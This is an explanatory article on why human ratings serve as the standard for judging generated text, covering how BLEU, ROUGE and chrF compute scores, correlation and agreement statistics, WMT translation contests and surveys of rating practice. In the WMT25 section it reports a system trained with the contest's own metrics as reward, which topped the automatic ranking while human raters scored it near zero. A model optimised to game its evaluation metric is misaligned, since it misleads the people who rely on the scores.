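# Human evaluation of generated text and the limits of BLEU and ROUGE

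## Why people are treated as the final judges of generated text

Generated text is text that a computer system writes, such as a translation, a summary, a story or a chat reply. To find out whether one version of a system writes better than another, its developers can ask people to rate the output or run a program that computes a score. The best-known scoring programs are BLEU, which researchers introduced for translation in 2002, and ROUGE, which followed for summaries in 2003. Both count the words that the generated text shares with a text written by a person. Researchers treat human ratings as the standard and check the programs' scores against them.

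People are treated as the final judges first of all because most writing tasks have no single correct answer. For example, a sample file supplied with the rating software for *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) includes the German sentence "Die sehr hungrige Raupe schlüpfte". A translator could write "The very hungry caterpillar hatched", "The famished caterpillar hatched" or "The caterpillar came out of its egg, very hungry", and someone who knows both languages would accept any of them. The file contains three translations: "The famished larva hatched", "The hungry caterpillar hatched" and "The very hungry caterpillar ate". The last is wrong, since *schlüpfte* means "hatched", but four of its five words match "The very hungry caterpillar hatched". "The famished larva hatched" is a bit clinical but correct, and only two of its four words match.

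Even very restricted writing varies like this. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems* (2006), Belz and Reiter studied wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, which use about 90 word forms. They asked two meteorologists to rewrite existing forecasts. The two rewrites for 5 October 2000 differ from the original and from each other, though all three texts are what a competent forecaster would write. The original had the wind "falling" variable by late evening. One meteorologist changed that to "decreasing", and the other kept "falling" but added that an earlier shift in direction would come "by 1800".

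A reference text is a human-written answer kept for comparison, and a metric is a program that scores texts. Overlap metrics such as BLEU, ROUGE and chrF count the words, characters or n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or characters) that a text shares with a reference. Trained metrics such as COMET use a neural network that learns from past human ratings to predict how people would rate a new text, sometimes with a reference and sometimes from the source alone. Language-model judges are large language models instructed to rate or compare texts.

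Human raters also follow set procedures. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a common procedure in translation research, the annotator sees the source next to the translation, marks each error as minor or major, and then scores the passage from 0 to 100.

### Correlation, levels and agreement

To check a metric against people, researchers compute a correlation, a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's version is

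$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $x_i$ is the human score of item $i$, $y_i$ is the metric's score for it, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages. It comes out high when the points lie near a rising straight line. Rank correlation ignores distances and looks only at order. Kendall's version goes through every pair of items, counts the pairs that both sets of scores put in the same order, subtracts the pairs in opposite order, and divides by the number of pairs. Here is an invented case with four translation systems:

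| System | People | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 70 | 20 | 21 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 22 |
| D | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| Pearson with people | | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Kendall with people | | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Metric 1 ranks A and B in the wrong order, so one of the six pairs is wrong and Kendall's tau is (5 - 1)/6. Metric 2 ranks all four correctly, but it scores A, B and C as nearly equal and D as far ahead, whereas people's ratings were evenly spaced. Pearson's correlation is about the same for both metrics, but Kendall's tau is higher for Metric 2.

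The result also depends on which scores researchers put into the formula. A segment-level comparison uses the scores of single stretches of text, usually sentences or paragraphs. A system-level comparison uses each system's average score over many texts. Suppose people give system X's three translations 90, 50 and 70, and system Y's 60, 40 and 50. A metric gives X's translations 50, 90 and 70, and Y's 40, 60 and 50. Both sets of scores average 70 for X and 50 for Y, so the metric agrees perfectly with people at system level. But within each system it ranks the translations in reverse order, giving the top score to the one people liked least. Errors on single texts can cancel out in an average, so a good system-level result doesn't show that the score of any one translation is reliable.

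Real metrics are less extreme, but the level matters for them as well. *Hy-MT3* (2026) reports that chrF reached 0.890 at system level and 0.601 at segment level on the 2026 data from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. The system-level figure is a pairwise accuracy and the segment-level figure is a Pearson correlation of score differences, so the size of the gap isn't very meaningful. The level can also change which kind of metric looks best. At the 2025 conference, large language models did well at system level, but baseline metrics that use a reference text beat them at segment level (Lavie, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

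Researchers also measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how closely different people's judgements of the same texts match. The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose two raters sort ten translations into acceptable and unacceptable. Each accepts nine and rejects one, but they reject different ones, so they agree on eight of the ten. If each had accepted nine in ten at random, their expected agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement with the formula $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Here kappa is (0.80 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = -0.11, slightly worse than chance. If each rater had accepted five and rejected five, and they had still agreed on eight, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. Because kappa makes restrictive assumptions of its own, van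 der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, advise researchers to publish the plain percentage alongside it.

### The argument for the human standard

The argument for human judges starts from the purpose of text, which is for somebody to read it and understand, decide or enjoy something. Van der Lee and colleagues adopt a definition from Renkema's work on text quality, in which a text is good if the writer succeeds in conveying their intentions to the reader. To do that, the writer has to reach the goal while meeting the reader's expectations, choose language that fits the goal, and avoid errors. Those expectations depend on the reader, so nobody can find them out by inspecting the words alone.

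So the quality of a text depends partly on how competent readers judge it, and the wind forecasts show the problem with leaving them out. In the archive that Belz and Reiter used, "later" occurs 837 times and "by midnight" only 184 times, so a program that follows frequencies will tend to choose "later". Forecast readers dislike that use of the word because it means something else in another type of forecast, so the developers of a rule-based system called SumTime chose "by midnight". Both expert and non-expert readers gave SumTime the highest average score of the five systems in the study, while BLEU and ROUGE both ranked a statistical system first. That comparison rests on only 18 forecasts, but the problem with "later" doesn't depend on the sample size. The fault exists only for people who read forecasts, and a program that followed the most common wording in the archive would reproduce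 it.

Readers' reactions make up only part of a text's quality. Whether the wind will drop to 4–8 knots depends on the weather data, and no reader's opinion changes the answer. (In the study, only the experts saw the data along with the forecast.) Adequacy, which is how fully and correctly a text conveys the meaning it should convey, doesn't depend on opinion either. A bilingual reader who spots a mistranslation has found an error that was already there. Fluency, which is how grammatical and natural a text reads to a native speaker, is closer to being made up of readers' reactions, so the case for human judges is strongest there. People are also very good at detecting errors in adequacy, provided that they know both languages and can see the source.

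A reader cannot interpret a BLEU score of 0.3 by itself. Belz and Reiter held that researchers have good reason to use such scores only once they know that the scores correlate with human evaluations, and the field follows that rule. WMT (2026) ranks the entries in its metrics contest by their correlation with human scores, both for segments and for whole test sets. Trained metrics also learn from human ratings before they are tested against new ones.

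A metric's authority therefore comes from the people whose ratings it matched. When BLEU and a large, careful panel of readers disagree about which summary is better, the only reason to trust BLEU is its past agreement with such panels. Validation does not by itself prove that people should be the final judges, because using agreement with people as the test already assumes it. The case for human judges rests on the earlier points about what text is for and who can tell whether it succeeds.

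Automatic metrics that rely on human ratings for their authority can also be trusted only as far as those ratings extend. A low-resource language has little digital text, few language tools and few trained raters, however many people speak it. Examples include Bhojpuri, which tens of millions of people speak in India and Nepal, and Maasai, which is spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. When WMT's organisers prepared an automatic ranking in 2025, they left out trained metrics and language-model judges for both languages because nobody had established that these were reliable there. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) report in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that they used chrF++, a variant of chrF, instead, even though it has repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgements.

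### The WMT contests

WMT, which has compared translation systems every year since 2006, is a clear example of human judgment being treated as the standard. In 2025 the organisers had 60 systems to evaluate, too many for people to rate them all. For English to Japanese alone, annotators made 7,182 ratings at an average of 89 seconds each, or about 178 hours of work. So the organisers first combined several trained metrics and language-model judges into one ranking, AutoRank, and used it to choose about 18 systems per language pair for human rating. They published that ranking early, with the warning that human evaluation "is more reliable and will supersede these results".

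In AutoRank, the automatic ranking, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first for every language pair but one. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall in the human evaluation, placing in the top group for 14 of 16 pairs. The two rankings differed most for English to Egyptian Arabic.

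| Translation | AutoRank | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Human translator | none | 78.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
| CommandA | 8.6 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8 | 60.6 |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Wenyiil | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The human scores are more believable than the automatic ones here, partly because the organisers could explain why the automatic scores were high. The developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT had trained it using close relatives of the contest's own metrics as the reward, and other systems that used metrics in training or in choosing their output showed similar drops. Systems also tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task was Egyptian Arabic, and metrics that work without a reference usually have no information about which language the output should be in. An educated Egyptian can read Modern Standard Arabic, so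 a score of 3 probably means that the raters treated the wrong variety as a failed translation, not that they found the text unintelligible. There were only three raters, but their scores on a shared set of texts correlated at 0.96, so the low marks didn't depend on who rated which text.

For other languages, the automatic ranking was much closer to the human one. Shy-hunyuan-MT came second for Chinese with 88.2 points, against 88.4 for the winner, and shared the top group for Korean. But its AutoRank was 1.0 in all three languages, so someone with only the automatic scores could not have known which ranking was wrong.

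For 2026 the organisers went further, planning to release no preliminary automatic results and to have people rate every submitted system except obviously broken ones (WMT, 2026). Many language pairs would also have no human reference text. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues built substitutes for ten of these pairs (*In the Blind*, 2026). Seven models produced candidate translations, three trained metrics scored them without a reference, and a program kept the best-scoring candidate for each document. Language-identification software then flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected translations as being in the wrong language, though nine of these were false alarms involving Indonesian. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. The metrics had given fluent text in the wrong language higher scores than correct translations.

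Kanojia and colleagues fixed the selection by penalizing text in the wrong language. In the human ratings, some of their references were competitive with the strongest systems. Others scored up to 17 points lower, in cases where the program had not chosen a leading model's candidate. Even references by professional translators reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs that had them in 2025. Readers therefore have to judge reference texts too, and their judgement is the standard in these contests.

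### Ratings and usefulness

The main objection to treating people as the final judges comes from those who agree that text is for readers. They argue that what matters is whether the text does its job, and that a human rating, like a BLEU or ROUGE score, is a stand-in for that. For example, a patient may rate a translated leaflet 90 out of 100 and still take the wrong dose.

Researchers distinguish two kinds of human evaluation. Intrinsic evaluation asks about properties of the text, typically by having people read it and rate its fluency or clarity. Extrinsic evaluation measures the text's effect in use. Belz and Reiter list some ways to do this: measuring how well people perform a task with the help of different texts, how much experts change a text before releasing it, and how quickly people read it. The two kinds of evaluation can give different results. Van der Lee and colleagues point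 out that two texts may convey their message equally well even if one is more fluent, so above some minimum, extra fluency may not make a text more effective. Improving one quality can also worsen another. A short report that includes every fact from a large body of data may be more complete but harder to follow than one that leaves some out, and separate ratings of completeness and readability won't show which version helps the reader more.

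The objection to relying on ratings is right in principle. If a translated manual earns high ratings but mechanics who use it make more mistakes, the mistakes should settle whether the manual is any good. But the objection doesn't support using BLEU or ROUGE instead, because an extrinsic test still relies on people. It measures readers' performance rather than their opinions, and an overlap count is further from that performance than a rating is.

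Extrinsic tests are also scarce. Van der Lee and colleagues found three in the 89 papers they examined from two 2018 conferences, or 3%. An earlier survey of papers from 2005 to 2014 had put the share at nearly a quarter. Such tests take more time and money than any other kind of evaluation, but that was already true when they were more common. They think the more likely cause of the decline is that researchers had moved to small tasks with no actual use, such as rewording a sentence. General-purpose translation has the opposite problem of too many uses. The same system translates news stories and chat threads, and no single task represents both.

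Rating scales can partly meet the objection. In the procedure of Zouhar and colleagues, a score of 85 to 100 means that the translation needs little or no proofreading, 45 to 60 that it is usable only after substantial revision, and 20 or below that someone must retranslate the passage from scratch. An annotator using these descriptions is estimating how much work the text needs before it can be used. An actual count of an editor's changes would be better evidence than this estimate.

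### A standard that can be wrong

Van der Lee and colleagues call human evaluation the "gold standard" for judging a system's overall quality. A gold standard is the best available reference for checking other measurements, but it can still have errors, and human ratings do. In the main experiment of Zouhar and colleagues, two professional translators scoring the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points out of 100 on average.

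A single rater can even do worse than a metric. Belz and Reiter found that individual experts had a mean correlation of 0.799 with the expert panel's average, while NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rarer n-grams, had a correlation of 0.822. This favors NIST over a single expert, at least for the five forecast systems in that study. But both figures measure closeness to the panel's average, so the panel is still the standard for judging the metric.

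Researchers also rely on human judgment when they distrust a set of ratings. In the 2025 contest, some annotators of Serbian marked whole passages as wrong merely because they were in the Latin alphabet instead of the Cyrillic one, and gave those passages anything from 10 to 90 points. An automatic count of Latin and Cyrillic words could show which systems had used the wrong alphabet, but not how good the translations were. Kocmi and colleagues report that a translation researcher therefore reread 40 documents in nine versions and scored them again. The second reading left Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of the human translator and suggested that the official scores had been too high for two other systems.

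## How BLEU and ROUGE compute a score, and what the formulas leave out

Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") in 2002 because human evaluation took too long to repeat after every small change to a translation system. Summarization researchers had the same problem, and Lin wrote in *ROUGE* (2004) that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of the Document Understanding Conference, a yearly contest for summarization systems, would take over 3,000 hours. Lin and Eduard Hovy had shown in 2003 that counts like BLEU's could score summaries, and the ROUGE package gathered several such counts into one program.

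### BLEU

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the generated text's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Take the reference "the committee did not approve the plan", which has seven words. Plain precision is easy to exploit: a text consisting of "the" seven times would score 7/7, because "the" occurs in the reference. So BLEU gives credit for an n-gram at most as many times as the reference contains it. The reference has "the" twice, and the text gets 2/7. With this clipping, the precision for n-grams of length $n$ is

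$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(C(g),\,R(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} C(g)}$$

where $C(g)$ is the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in the generated text and $R(g)$ is the number of times it occurs in the reference. (With several references, $R(g)$ is the largest number in any one of them.) BLEU normally scores a whole test set at once, so the program adds up the matches and the totals over all sentences before it divides.

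Standard BLEU computes this precision for n-grams of one, two, three and four words. Single-word matches measure vocabulary, and longer matches also reflect word order. Precision usually falls as n-grams get longer, because one wrong word keeps every n-gram that contains it from matching. BLEU combines the four precisions with a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, because an ordinary average would mostly reflect the single-word precision. Halving a precision lowers the geometric mean by the same proportion whichever of the four it is, and if any of them is zero, the whole score is zero.

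Precision cannot detect missing text. Every n-gram in the fragment "the committee did not" occurs in the reference, so all four precisions are 1. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the generated text and $r$ the length of the reference. The fragment gets $e^{1-7/4} = 0.47$, which is still high for a sentence that stops before its main verb. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), call the penalty a stopgap because BLEU does not measure recall, the share of the reference that the generated text covers. Recall is hard to define when there are several references.

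The brevity penalty can affect a BLEU score as much as the wording does. In *CrisiLangs*, Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026) had a language model write emergency warnings in five languages. In one setup, before they trained the model for the task, its warnings averaged 173 characters, while the references averaged 304. The warnings got a BLEU score of 0.056, which would have been 0.114 without the brevity penalty.

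### ROUGE

ROUGE starts from recall. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that the generated text contains:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(C(g),\,R(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} R(g)}$$

ROUGE has the same numerator as BLEU but a different denominator. Researchers now often report an F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. For "the committee did approve the plan", all six words match, so precision is 6/6, recall is 6/7 and ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.92.

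ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the generated text gives precision. Lin's example compares the reference "police killed the gunman" with two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one pair of neighbouring words with the reference ("the gunman"), so ROUGE-2 scores them equally. ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the first, which has three words in the right order, and 0.50 to the second, which reverses who killed whom. But "the gunman police killed" also gets 0.50, because ROUGE-L counts either "the gunman" or "police killed", but not both. Other variants in Lin's package are more sensitive to word order. ROUGE-W gives extra credit for consecutive matches,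 and ROUGE-S counts all pairs of words that keep their order, however far apart they are.

### One reference, three candidates

Here are three candidates for the committee sentence, with F1 for the ROUGE scores:

| Generated text | Meaning | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee did approve the plan | reversed | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| The panel rejected the proposal | kept | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
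| The plan did not approve the committee | roles swapped | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The candidate with swapped roles has n-gram precisions of 7/7, 5/6, 2/5 and 1/4 for lengths one to four. Its BLEU score is the fourth root of their product, 0.54, with no brevity penalty because the candidate and reference are the same length. Neither of the other candidates shares a four-word sequence with the reference, so their BLEU scores without smoothing are zero. The table uses exponential smoothing, a common fix, which counts half a match for the shortest n-gram length that has no matches, a quarter of a match for the next, and so on.

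The only candidate that a reader would accept comes last in every column, partly because the formulas do not weight words by importance. Leaving out "not" lowers ROUGE-1 to 0.92, as does leaving out the first "the". How much a missing word lowers BLEU depends on how many n-grams the gap breaks. The sentence scores 0.43 without "not" and 0.51 without "did", an omission that is ungrammatical but leaves the meaning clear. The NIST metric gives extra weight to rarer n-grams, which helps when a system drops a name or a technical term, but "not" is a common word.

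Synonyms don't match either. "Panel", "rejected" and "proposal" count as wrong words, so "the cat ate the soup" would get the same score as "the panel rejected the proposal" in all four columns.

The same problem occurs with real translations. Callison-Burch and colleagues compare two outputs from a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute. The original sentence was about Kharazi, an Iranian minister, boycotting a conference because Jordan's king had accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. In one output, he "will not attend the conference" and the king accused Iran of "interfering". The other output was garbled and left out the boycott.

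| Output | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Adequacy (two judges, out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 24 | 19 | 15 | 12 | 5 and 4 |
| Garbled | 27 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 3 and 2 |

The counts are matches with four reference translations. The garbled output has more matching words, but the clear one has more matching four-word sequences. The researchers chose this pair to make their point, so it doesn't show how often such cases occur.

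### How many word orders share a score

BLEU's longer n-grams catch some scrambled sentences but miss others. In "The plan did not approve the committee", "plan did" is the only pair of neighbouring words that doesn't occur in the reference. Splitting the sentence between those two words and swapping the parts gives "did not approve the committee the plan", which is ungrammatical but still has a BLEU score of 0.54.

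Callison-Burch and colleagues turn this into a general count. A text of $k$ words has $k-1$ pairs of neighbouring words. If $b$ of those pairs match the reference, there are $k-1-b$ places to cut, and cutting at all of them leaves $k-b$ blocks. No matching n-gram crosses a cut, so someone can put the blocks in any of

$$(k-b)!$$

orders without losing a match. Their main example is a machine translation about a prisoner who "appeared calm" on the way to a plane. It has 18 tokens, counting punctuation, and 10 matching pairs. That makes 8 blocks and 8! = 40,320 orders, including one that begins "which will he was , when taken Appeared calm". For some longer translations in the same contest, the number of orders was greater than $10^{73}$. Words that match nothing are also free to change. In the prisoner sentence, "when" and "taken" could become "black" and "helicopters" at no cost.

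They call this a theoretical point, and the huge numbers need careful interpretation. Almost all of these orders are incoherent text that no current system would produce, and the count shrinks as a translation gets closer to the reference. The argument establishes that two texts with the same BLEU score can differ enormously in quality, but only measured correlations with human ratings can show whether they often do among the outputs people actually compare.

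The argument still applies even though systems have improved, because a fluent translation can share few word pairs with the reference simply by using other words. "The panel rejected the proposal" shares none, and BLEU and every ROUGE metric in the table each give the same score to all 60 distinct orders of its five words. BLEU can therefore hardly detect whether the words of a good paraphrase are in a sensible order.

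### Word endings and chrF

Matching whole words causes a further problem in languages that put a lot of grammar into word endings. In Turkish, *evlerimizde* means "in our houses" and *evlerimizden* means "from our houses". If the reference has *evlerimizde* and a system writes *evlerimizden*, the word doesn't match, and an overlap count treats it like an unrelated word. The same mistake in English would replace only "in" with "from", and "our houses" would still match.

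chrF softens this by counting character n-grams, normally of one to six characters. It averages the precision over the six lengths to get $P$ and the recall to get $R$, and combines them as

$$\text{chrF}_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

with $\beta = 2$ as the usual setting, which gives recall more influence than precision. *Evlerimizden* contains every character sequence in *evlerimizde*, so recall is 1. Precision is 11/12 for single characters, 10/11 for pairs and so on down to 6/7 for runs of six, with an average of 0.89. The chrF score is 0.98.

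That score is better than zero for a word that is mostly right, but it is high for an error that changes where something happens. *Evimizde* ("in our house") has the correct "in" but a singular where the reference has a plural, and it scores only 0.47. A reader might well consider "from" the worse mistake. The gap between 0.98 and 0.47 arises because one extra letter at the end breaks few character sequences, while three missing letters in the middle break many. Synonyms also get little credit from chrF unless their spellings are similar. The variant chrF++ adds single words and word pairs to the character counts.

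### More references

The standard remedy for missing synonyms is to add reference texts. If "the panel rejected the proposal" becomes a second reference, that candidate's ROUGE-1 score rises from 0.33 to 1. Extra references can also noticeably raise the score for a whole test set. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's English-to-Finnish translations from the 2017 WMT contest and got 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two, on the 0-to-100 scale that BLEU programs normally use. The translations were identical, so scores from test sets with different numbers of references aren't comparable. Post points out that some well-known Arabic and Chinese test sets have four references and produce scores in the high 40s and above, which can give the impression that systems translate those languages unusually well.

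References cover only a small share of the possible paraphrases. "The committee turned the plan down" is also correct, but neither reference contains "turned" or "down". BLEU also combines matches from different references. Every word of "the panel did approve the proposal" occurs in at least one of the two references, so its single-word precision is 1, although it contradicts both. Callison-Burch and colleagues note that each added reference increases the risk of such mixtures. ROUGE avoids combining matches by comparing the text with each reference separately and taking the best result, but it still gives this sentence a ROUGE-1 score of 0.73.

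### What the software changes

Before a program can count words, it has to split the text into tokens. If it leaves the full stop attached to "plan." in one text but separates it in the other, the two words don't match. Post measured the effect by scoring one system's output in 12 translation directions and changing only how the output and reference were split. The scores differed by about one point on average. The difference reached 1.4 points for English to Turkish (18.5 against 19.9) and 1.8 for German to English (31.2 against 33.0), which is more than the gain many papers reported from a new method.

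Some preparation steps inflate the score. Many older systems replaced rare words with a placeholder. When Post did this to the reference as well, the English-to-Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4, because different rare words now counted as matches. People can alter the reference by accident. Post had found that one of his own workflows did so, causing an error of half a point.

His solution was SacreBLEU, a program that takes untokenized output, downloads the reference and tokenizes the text itself, so users never handle the reference. It also prints its settings on one line. Gonella and colleagues report `nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.6.0`, which specifies one reference, case-sensitive matching, WMT's standard tokenizer and exponential smoothing. Two scores on the same test set are comparable if these lines match.

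*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that many researchers still copied BLEU scores from other papers without knowing how the text had been split, and that those who used SacreBLEU often didn't report its settings. Cleaning up punctuation and splitting the text aggressively could add several points to a score. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2022) rescored earlier non-autoregressive systems and found that processed references had shifted their scores by up to 1.7 points.

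ROUGE software can produce meaningless scores for text in non-Latin scripts. The original Perl program did not support Unicode, the standard encoding for the world's scripts, and *Conceptual Text Summarizer* (2017) reports that it gave unrealistically high scores to Persian summaries. Gonella and colleagues found that the default tokenizer in a widely used successor from Google keeps only Latin letters and digits, discarding all Cyrillic and Greek characters. It kept about 2% of the tokens in their Bulgarian references and about 5% in their Greek ones, mostly numbers and names in Latin script.

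The default tokenizer in Google's ROUGE program reduces "Обадете се на 112", Bulgarian for "Call 112", to "112". The Bulgarian for "Do not call 112" also becomes "112", so it gets a perfect ROUGE score against the original warning, while a correct paraphrase that leaves out the number gets zero. Gonella and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying a tokenizer that handles all scripts. Hugging Face's evaluation library, which many researchers use to run Google's program, makes that step optional. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns that users who skip it can get scores at or near zero for languages in non-Latin scripts.

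A tokenizer that keeps all the letters still has to decide what counts as a word. In languages such as Hebrew and Arabic, where one written word can contain several grammatical parts, that choice can change the correlation between metric scores and human ratings from negative to slightly positive, according to *Beyond N-Grams* (2025). No single tokenizer works well for every language. *Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) used a multilingual version of ROUGE where it supported the language, a separate program for Korean, and a simple splitter based on words and punctuation for Greek, Persian, Polish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese. It also reduced words to their stems in the 13 languages for which a stemmer was available, including Turkish and Hindi. Its Turkish and Korean ROUGE scores are therefore based on different units, and comparing them doesn't show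 which language the system writes better.

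## What raters are asked to judge: surveys of practice

Researchers often ask raters to judge different things under the same name. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) compares three papers from 2020 that each evaluated "fluency". One defined it as grammatical and syntactically well-formed text, and another as text that follows the grammar and "accords with the correct logic". The third gave barely more than the word itself. "The ice was so hot that it froze the kettle" is grammatical but illogical, so it is fluent by the first definition but not by the second. A metric could therefore match the fluency ratings in one of these papers and not in another, even if no rater made a mistake.

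### Names and definitions

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, searched all 578 papers from the main conferences on text generation between 2000 and 2019 and found 165 with a human evaluation. These papers contained 478 evaluations of single criteria, under 204 different names. After they grouped the names that meant the same thing, 71 distinct criteria remained.

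The same name could also cover several criteria. "Fluency" stood for 15 different criteria or combinations of criteria, "readability" for 10 and "coherence" for 8. Some papers that reported fluency measured only grammar, and others measured how human the text seemed.

Readers of these papers often can't tell what raters were asked to judge. Of the 478 evaluations, the papers didn't define the criterion for 279, didn't give the question that raters saw for 311, and didn't name the criterion for 98. These gaps also make the count of 71 criteria uncertain. In a trial on ten other papers, nine of the researchers classified the criteria independently, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.12. They later improved their guidelines but still needed 25 to 30 minutes per paper to find the details.

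Some of the questions that papers did print were faulty. Howcroft and colleagues counted 50 that combined two or more criteria, for example by asking how grammatical and readable a text is. Suppose a text is easy to read but full of small grammatical errors. A rater who cares about grammar might give it 2 out of 5, and one who cares about ease of reading might give it 4. The average of 3 matches neither rating, and the raters seem to disagree even though they noticed the same things.

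Chatbot research has the same problem. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) lists more than 27 criteria and reports that nearly half of the "fluency" evaluations actually concerned grammaticality or naturalness. However, the list of things people rate may now be nearly complete. When Belz and colleagues checked 120 papers from 2022 to 2024 against their own list, they added only 19 criteria, for a total of 111, and nearly all of the additions came from evaluations with automatic metrics.

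### Reporting since 2018

In the 2018 papers that van der Lee and colleagues examined, fluency was the most common criterion, with 13 uses, followed by naturalness with eight. No other criterion was used more than five times, and 25 criteria appeared only once. More recently, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 on longer generated text, such as summaries, stories and dialogue, but not translation.

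| | 2018 papers | 2024–2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Give the number of raters | 55% | 77% |
| Median number of raters, where given | 4 | 3 |
| Median number of texts rated, where given | 100 | 170 |
| Report agreement between raters | 12.5% | 46% |

Reporting has probably improved, since the choice of papers can hardly explain a rise from one in eight to nearly half. The size of the improvement is less certain because the two surveys cover different conferences and tasks, and Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however little.

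Even by that lenient standard, reporting has large gaps. Of the recent papers, 98% name the criteria, but only about half include the guidelines for raters, and about half justify the choice of criteria. The median paper reported seven of the 20 such details that the survey checked, which included payment and recruitment. No research team calculated in advance how many ratings it needed to detect a difference between systems. The most common number of raters is three, but the papers rarely explain why three should be enough.

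Human evaluation has also become less common. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers. The share with human ratings fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, while the share with language-model judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. However, papers with a language-model judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to include human ratings, after adjustment for year, task and conference. The type of task made a bigger difference. Translation papers were about half as likely as papers on other tasks to have a human evaluation, and only 26% had one.

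### The main criteria

For each of six common criteria, the table gives one sentence that passes and one that fails. For adequacy, the source is the German *Morgen regnet es stark* ("It will rain heavily tomorrow"). For faithfulness, the source is a forecast that reads "Heavy rain will fall tomorrow. Rivers are already high." For appropriateness, the sentences are replies to someone who wrote "My house flooded last night".

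| Criterion | Question for the rater | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Does the text convey the full meaning correctly? | Expect heavy rain tomorrow. | It will rain tomorrow. |
| Faithfulness | Does the source support everything in the text? | It will rain tomorrow. | Heavy rain will flood the town tomorrow. |
| Grammaticality | Is the text free of grammatical errors? | A quantity of rain that is heavy will fall tomorrow. | It will rains heavily tomorrow. |
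| Fluency | Does the text read naturally to a native speaker? | It will rain heavily tomorrow. | A quantity of rain that is heavy will fall tomorrow. |
| Coherence | Do the parts fit together logically? | Heavy rain is coming, so take an umbrella. | Heavy rain is coming, so water the garden tonight. |
| Appropriateness | Does the text suit the situation? | I'm so sorry. Are you somewhere safe? | Floods happen when rivers burst their banks. |

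If a forecast predicts heavy rain tomorrow, "It will rain tomorrow" fails as a translation because it leaves out "heavily", but it passes as a summary because the forecast supports it. Summaries have to leave things out, so faithfulness only rules out claims that the source doesn't support. A summary that says the town will flood is unfaithful to this forecast, even if the town does flood.

Fluency in the broad sense includes grammar, so a text with many grammatical errors fails both criteria. Howcroft and colleagues divide this broad sense into grammaticality, fluency (whether a text "flows well") and naturalness (whether a native speaker would be likely to write it in that situation). The division is useful when faults differ, as with the sentence about "a quantity of rain", which needs rewording, and "will rains", which needs one letter removed.

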